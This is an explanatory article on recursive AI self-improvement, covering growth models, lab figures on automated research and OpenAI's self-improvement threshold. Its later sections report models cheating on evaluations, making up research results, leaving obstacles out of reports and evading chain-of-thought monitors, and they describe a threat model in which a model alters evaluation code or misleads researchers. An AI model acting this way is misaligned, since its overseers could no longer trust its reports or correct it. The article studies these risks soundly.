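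In the slowing case from the table (λ = 1, β = 1.5), if the number of chips also doubled whenever software did, research effort would quadruple. Each doubling of software would then take 0.71 times as long as the last instead of 1.41 times, so progress would accelerate. Keeping this up would be much harder than it looks in the formula, because each doubling would soon take less time than building a chip factory.

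Genewein and colleagues discuss other possible frictions. High-quality training data may run out, although models might generate new data by acting in simulations and the real world. More advanced models may need so much computing power that they remain expensive to run despite efficiency gains. In fields like computer security, attackers and defenders may each use up the extra capacity trying to stay ahead of the other. Today's methods may also reach their limits by the end of the decade. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each effect as an open research question. Citing Thorstad, they also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

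Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is getting better at improving AI, because extra chips alone can speed up progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A system achieves positive *recursive gain* if the successor it helps to build can make a further advance of similar size with less work, or a bigger advance with the same resources and information. Sunehag counts this as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one successor to the next.

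An AI with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 would pass on a fixed stock of computers, because each doubling takes 0.71 times as many chip-hours as the last. The example with a growing stock of chips would fail. Its doublings come sooner and sooner, but each needs twice as many chips for 0.71 times as long, or 1.41 times as many chip-hours as the last. Sunehag thinks much of the progress in human history had this form. Writing, printing and computer networks let more people work in parallel and reuse one another's results, so progress could speed up even while each advance took more work.

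The result of the test also depends on whether one counts human hours or computation. When AI systems take over coding and experiments, each improvement can require fewer human hours but more computation. Sunehag points out that progress would then speed up if human effort had been limiting it.

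## AI laboratories that use their models to build the next ones

The companies that build language models are running the largest trial of the self-improvement loop. Their models write code, run experiments and help train other models, while people choose the research questions and decide which results to trust. No single program rewrites itself, so the question is how much of a laboratory's improvement comes from its models.

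Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. The companies have reasons to exaggerate their results to investors and understate them to regulators, and outsiders can check very little.

### What the models do

Models now help engineers write the training code for a new model, collect or generate text, start a run on thousands of chips and watch it for faults. They also help post-train and test the result.

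AI models have helped to produce training data for years. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles. Its preferences then help to train a model, so people judge far fewer answers. Models have also begun to oversee training. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training.

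A model can also run a whole stage of the process. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A researcher gave Sol a fairly loose prompt that covered the training settings, the choice of chips, the scripts for starting the run and how to verify it. Kathy Shi of OpenAI said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. But Sol was already more capable than Luna, and training a cheaper model is usually easier than training one that surpasses every existing model.

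GPT-6 Astra has edited another model's weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. On 93% of the problems in a 500-question mathematics test, the model repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Astra changed about 130,000 of the model's weights, or 0.016% of them. The model then repeated itself this way on 33% of the problems, and its score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

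The apparent sixfold gain in mathematical ability came mostly from fixing the looping. With the small model's "thinking" mode off, as its makers leave it by default, the unedited version already scores between 44% and 52%. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The experiment still goes further than the self-rewriting programs of recent years, which either changed only the scaffold or used an optimizer to select which weights to adjust. It shows that a model can repair a fault in a small network, but not that it can make a network reason better by editing its weights.

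### How much of the work they do

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared programs in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

The share of code that Claude writes overstates the time saved. Suppose that coding used to take 30% of a researcher's time and that Claude now does four fifths of it. She saves 24% of her time and works about 1.3 times as fast, but she loses some of that gain checking the code.

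In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, which rated its AI research and development by how far Claude had automated each piece of work. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's part by a similar amount each month, the percentages are too high but most of the rise is real. If they overrated it more in August than in February, or if researchers now describe their work differently, some of the rise may not be real.

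OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish a task without help. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

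OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives the agents' success rate as 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two more from a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

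| Task | Agents succeeded without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

These rates affect how much time an agent saves. Suppose that a task takes a person four hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and that the person has to start again if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 46%, the task takes her

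1 + 0.54 × 4 ≈ 3.2 hours

on average, so she works about 1.3 times as fast. At 79%, it takes 1.8 hours. At 25%, it takes four hours, and she might as well have done the task herself. In practice a failed attempt often contains something useful, but some errors also take much longer than an hour to find.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This effect could be large. For example, if researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring runs and writing code for finished models, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate could rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the model. Changes in delegation could also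 make the improvement look smaller than it is, because researchers who trust a new model may give it harder tasks.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, whatever the true success rate. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

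### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its July models, states that none of them reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first publicly released model to reach that level, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach it.

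OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model High for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. A model could reach it by being a better research scientist than any human, or by enabling OpenAI to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

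High therefore means useful assistance, and a laboratory could reach it without a large increase in its rate of progress. OpenAI put a very similar comparison to 28 of its researchers, and Infobae reports that 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This result measures the researchers' preferences rather than their output. They might prefer an agent because it is available at any hour and doesn't need a share of the credit.

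OpenAI also used five tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides into an initial and a secondary stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out from code and logs why a real OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
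| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a limit on time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and make predictions for examples it has not seen |

Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump. He thinks the tests do not give a full picture alone, but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. The tests cover real parts of AI research, and a model that trains networks faster helps every project that trains networks. But in all five tests, OpenAI sets the problem and decides what counts as a better answer, so they do not measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

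The two GPT-6.2 models also scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Their scores on several other tests differed greatly, so a single measure of general ability may be a poor predictor of how useful a model is in research.

Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-6.2 made for ordinary ChatGPT conversations also meets the High threshold.

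Outside evaluators have had trouble measuring such models. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR, which tests what AI systems can do, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

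| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level. That conclusion applies to the June model, not to GPT-6.2 Astra.

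### Who has the ideas

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 report for the research institute RAND. They found that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, and that several leading laboratories report that models write most of their new code. But no system that a laboratory has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

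Sarma and colleagues also point out that nobody systematically reports how much of the research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. OpenAI made a start on the last of these in its November report by asking its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from.

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers who worked on it for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas, though models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers working on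 post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

These are memories of conversations, and people don't always remember how they reached a conclusion. A researcher who has discussed a problem with an agent for a week may not know which of them first suggested the solution. But the difference between the two models is at least a sign that the division of labour is changing. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

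For now, agents are weak at the parts of research that are hardest to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that they struggle with research judgement, planning experiments, software quality and producing reliable results. Their work can appear complete but contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

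A small independent trial found much the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a budget of $3,000 and research questions from two machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

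Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents in this trial had to divide the problem into well-defined tasks themselves, which OpenAI's success rates do not test. An agent can complete every task on a list and still produce a poor paper if the list was wrong.

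People also supply the money, the chips and most of the text that models first learn from, and they decide whether training goes ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

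### Whether research is getting faster

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff how much of their team's headcount and, separately, how much of its computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% and 30%. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, so agents make each person's work about 1.7 times as valuable. The second means that a team with agents can manage with 70% of its computing power, so agents make that computing power about 1.4 times as valuable.

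Neither figure amounts to a doubling of progress. Even if the team had the equivalent of 1.7 times as many researchers, it would probably progress less than 1.7 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

People can also badly misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But the programmers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys.

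Progress in the models is a more direct check. According to the Russian summary, the models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch index since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17% higher, but the difference may not mean anything because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

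The work that agents do for each OpenAI researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. If agents were a close substitute for researchers, one might expect a much larger effect than the index shows. But much of that work went into models that OpenAI had yet to release, so its results could not appear in the index. Progress might also have slowed without agents, because ideas were getting harder to find.

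### How strong the feedback has to be

Technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. He based this partly on the models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks, which he read as flat. The success rates OpenAI published in November suggest improvement, although they depend on which tasks researchers delegate to the models. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

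The economists' growth model shows how strong it would have to be. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 for *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort, keeping up the same pace after a doubling of the software requires

2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78

times as much research effort, or 78% more. If AI systems do all the research, a doubling of the software doubles the effort, which is more than enough. If people still do much of the work, better software adds less. The table shows the result when extra effort speeds up research in proportion (λ = 1).

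| Extra research effort from one doubling of the software | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 times |
| 25% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times |
| 78% | the same |
| 100% | 0.89 times |

In the first row, the loop supplies only about an eighth of the extra effort it needs. The company can keep progress at the old pace by hiring more people and buying more computers, as the leading companies have done. An outsider would then see steady growth but could not tell from that alone how much came from the loop.

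Nobody has measured which row describes the laboratories today. The answer also depends heavily on *r*. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, 0.4, keeping the same pace would take 5.7 times as much effort after each doubling, and even full automation would not provide enough. At the high end, 3.6, it would take only 21% more effort.

Feedback that is weak today could become strong soon. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast models can only double the pace of research if people still do half of the work at their old speed, but the limit rises to a hundred times if people do only a hundredth. The last few jobs that need people therefore slow research far more than their share of the work suggests. OpenAI's figures do not measure how close the laboratories are to having only those jobs left, because a success rate on delegated tasks leaves out the work that nobody delegates.

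### Faults that could pass to the next model

A laboratory that uses its models to do research depends on them to report the results honestly. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model might change the code that evaluates other models, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. If it got past the automated checks and the human reviewers, it could weaken the research and safety measures that later models depend on.

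Milder versions of this already exist. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

Such faults make the loop less productive even if they cause no disaster. A false report that an experiment worked can waste weeks of a team's time, and the more often this happens, the more time people have to spend checking. Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents have the same access as a trusted employee to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an outsider who took control of one could secretly influence the systems it helps to build.

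### The advantages that the laboratories use

Much of the gain seems to come from running many copies for long hours. In October, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, the equivalent of nearly two agents running around the clock. At their busiest times, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran sixteen or more. To get the same amount of human help, a company would have to recruit and train people, whereas OpenAI can switch every agent to a better model when it finishes one.

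Agents also speed up research, but the time experiments take to run limits the gain. TechRadar reports that agents have cut the time needed to try out experimental tools from several days to one. An agent that monitors a training run cannot make it finish sooner, but it can detect a fault overnight and save the hours of computing that would be wasted before staff arrived.

The laboratories also benefit because software is easy to read and test from outside. An agent can open the code and logs of a failed experiment, change one setting and run it again. When Astra edited Qwen's weights, it used the same external access that a human engineer has to an open model. The agent does not need to know how its own network works to do any of this, and an equally good programmer with a different network could do the same job.
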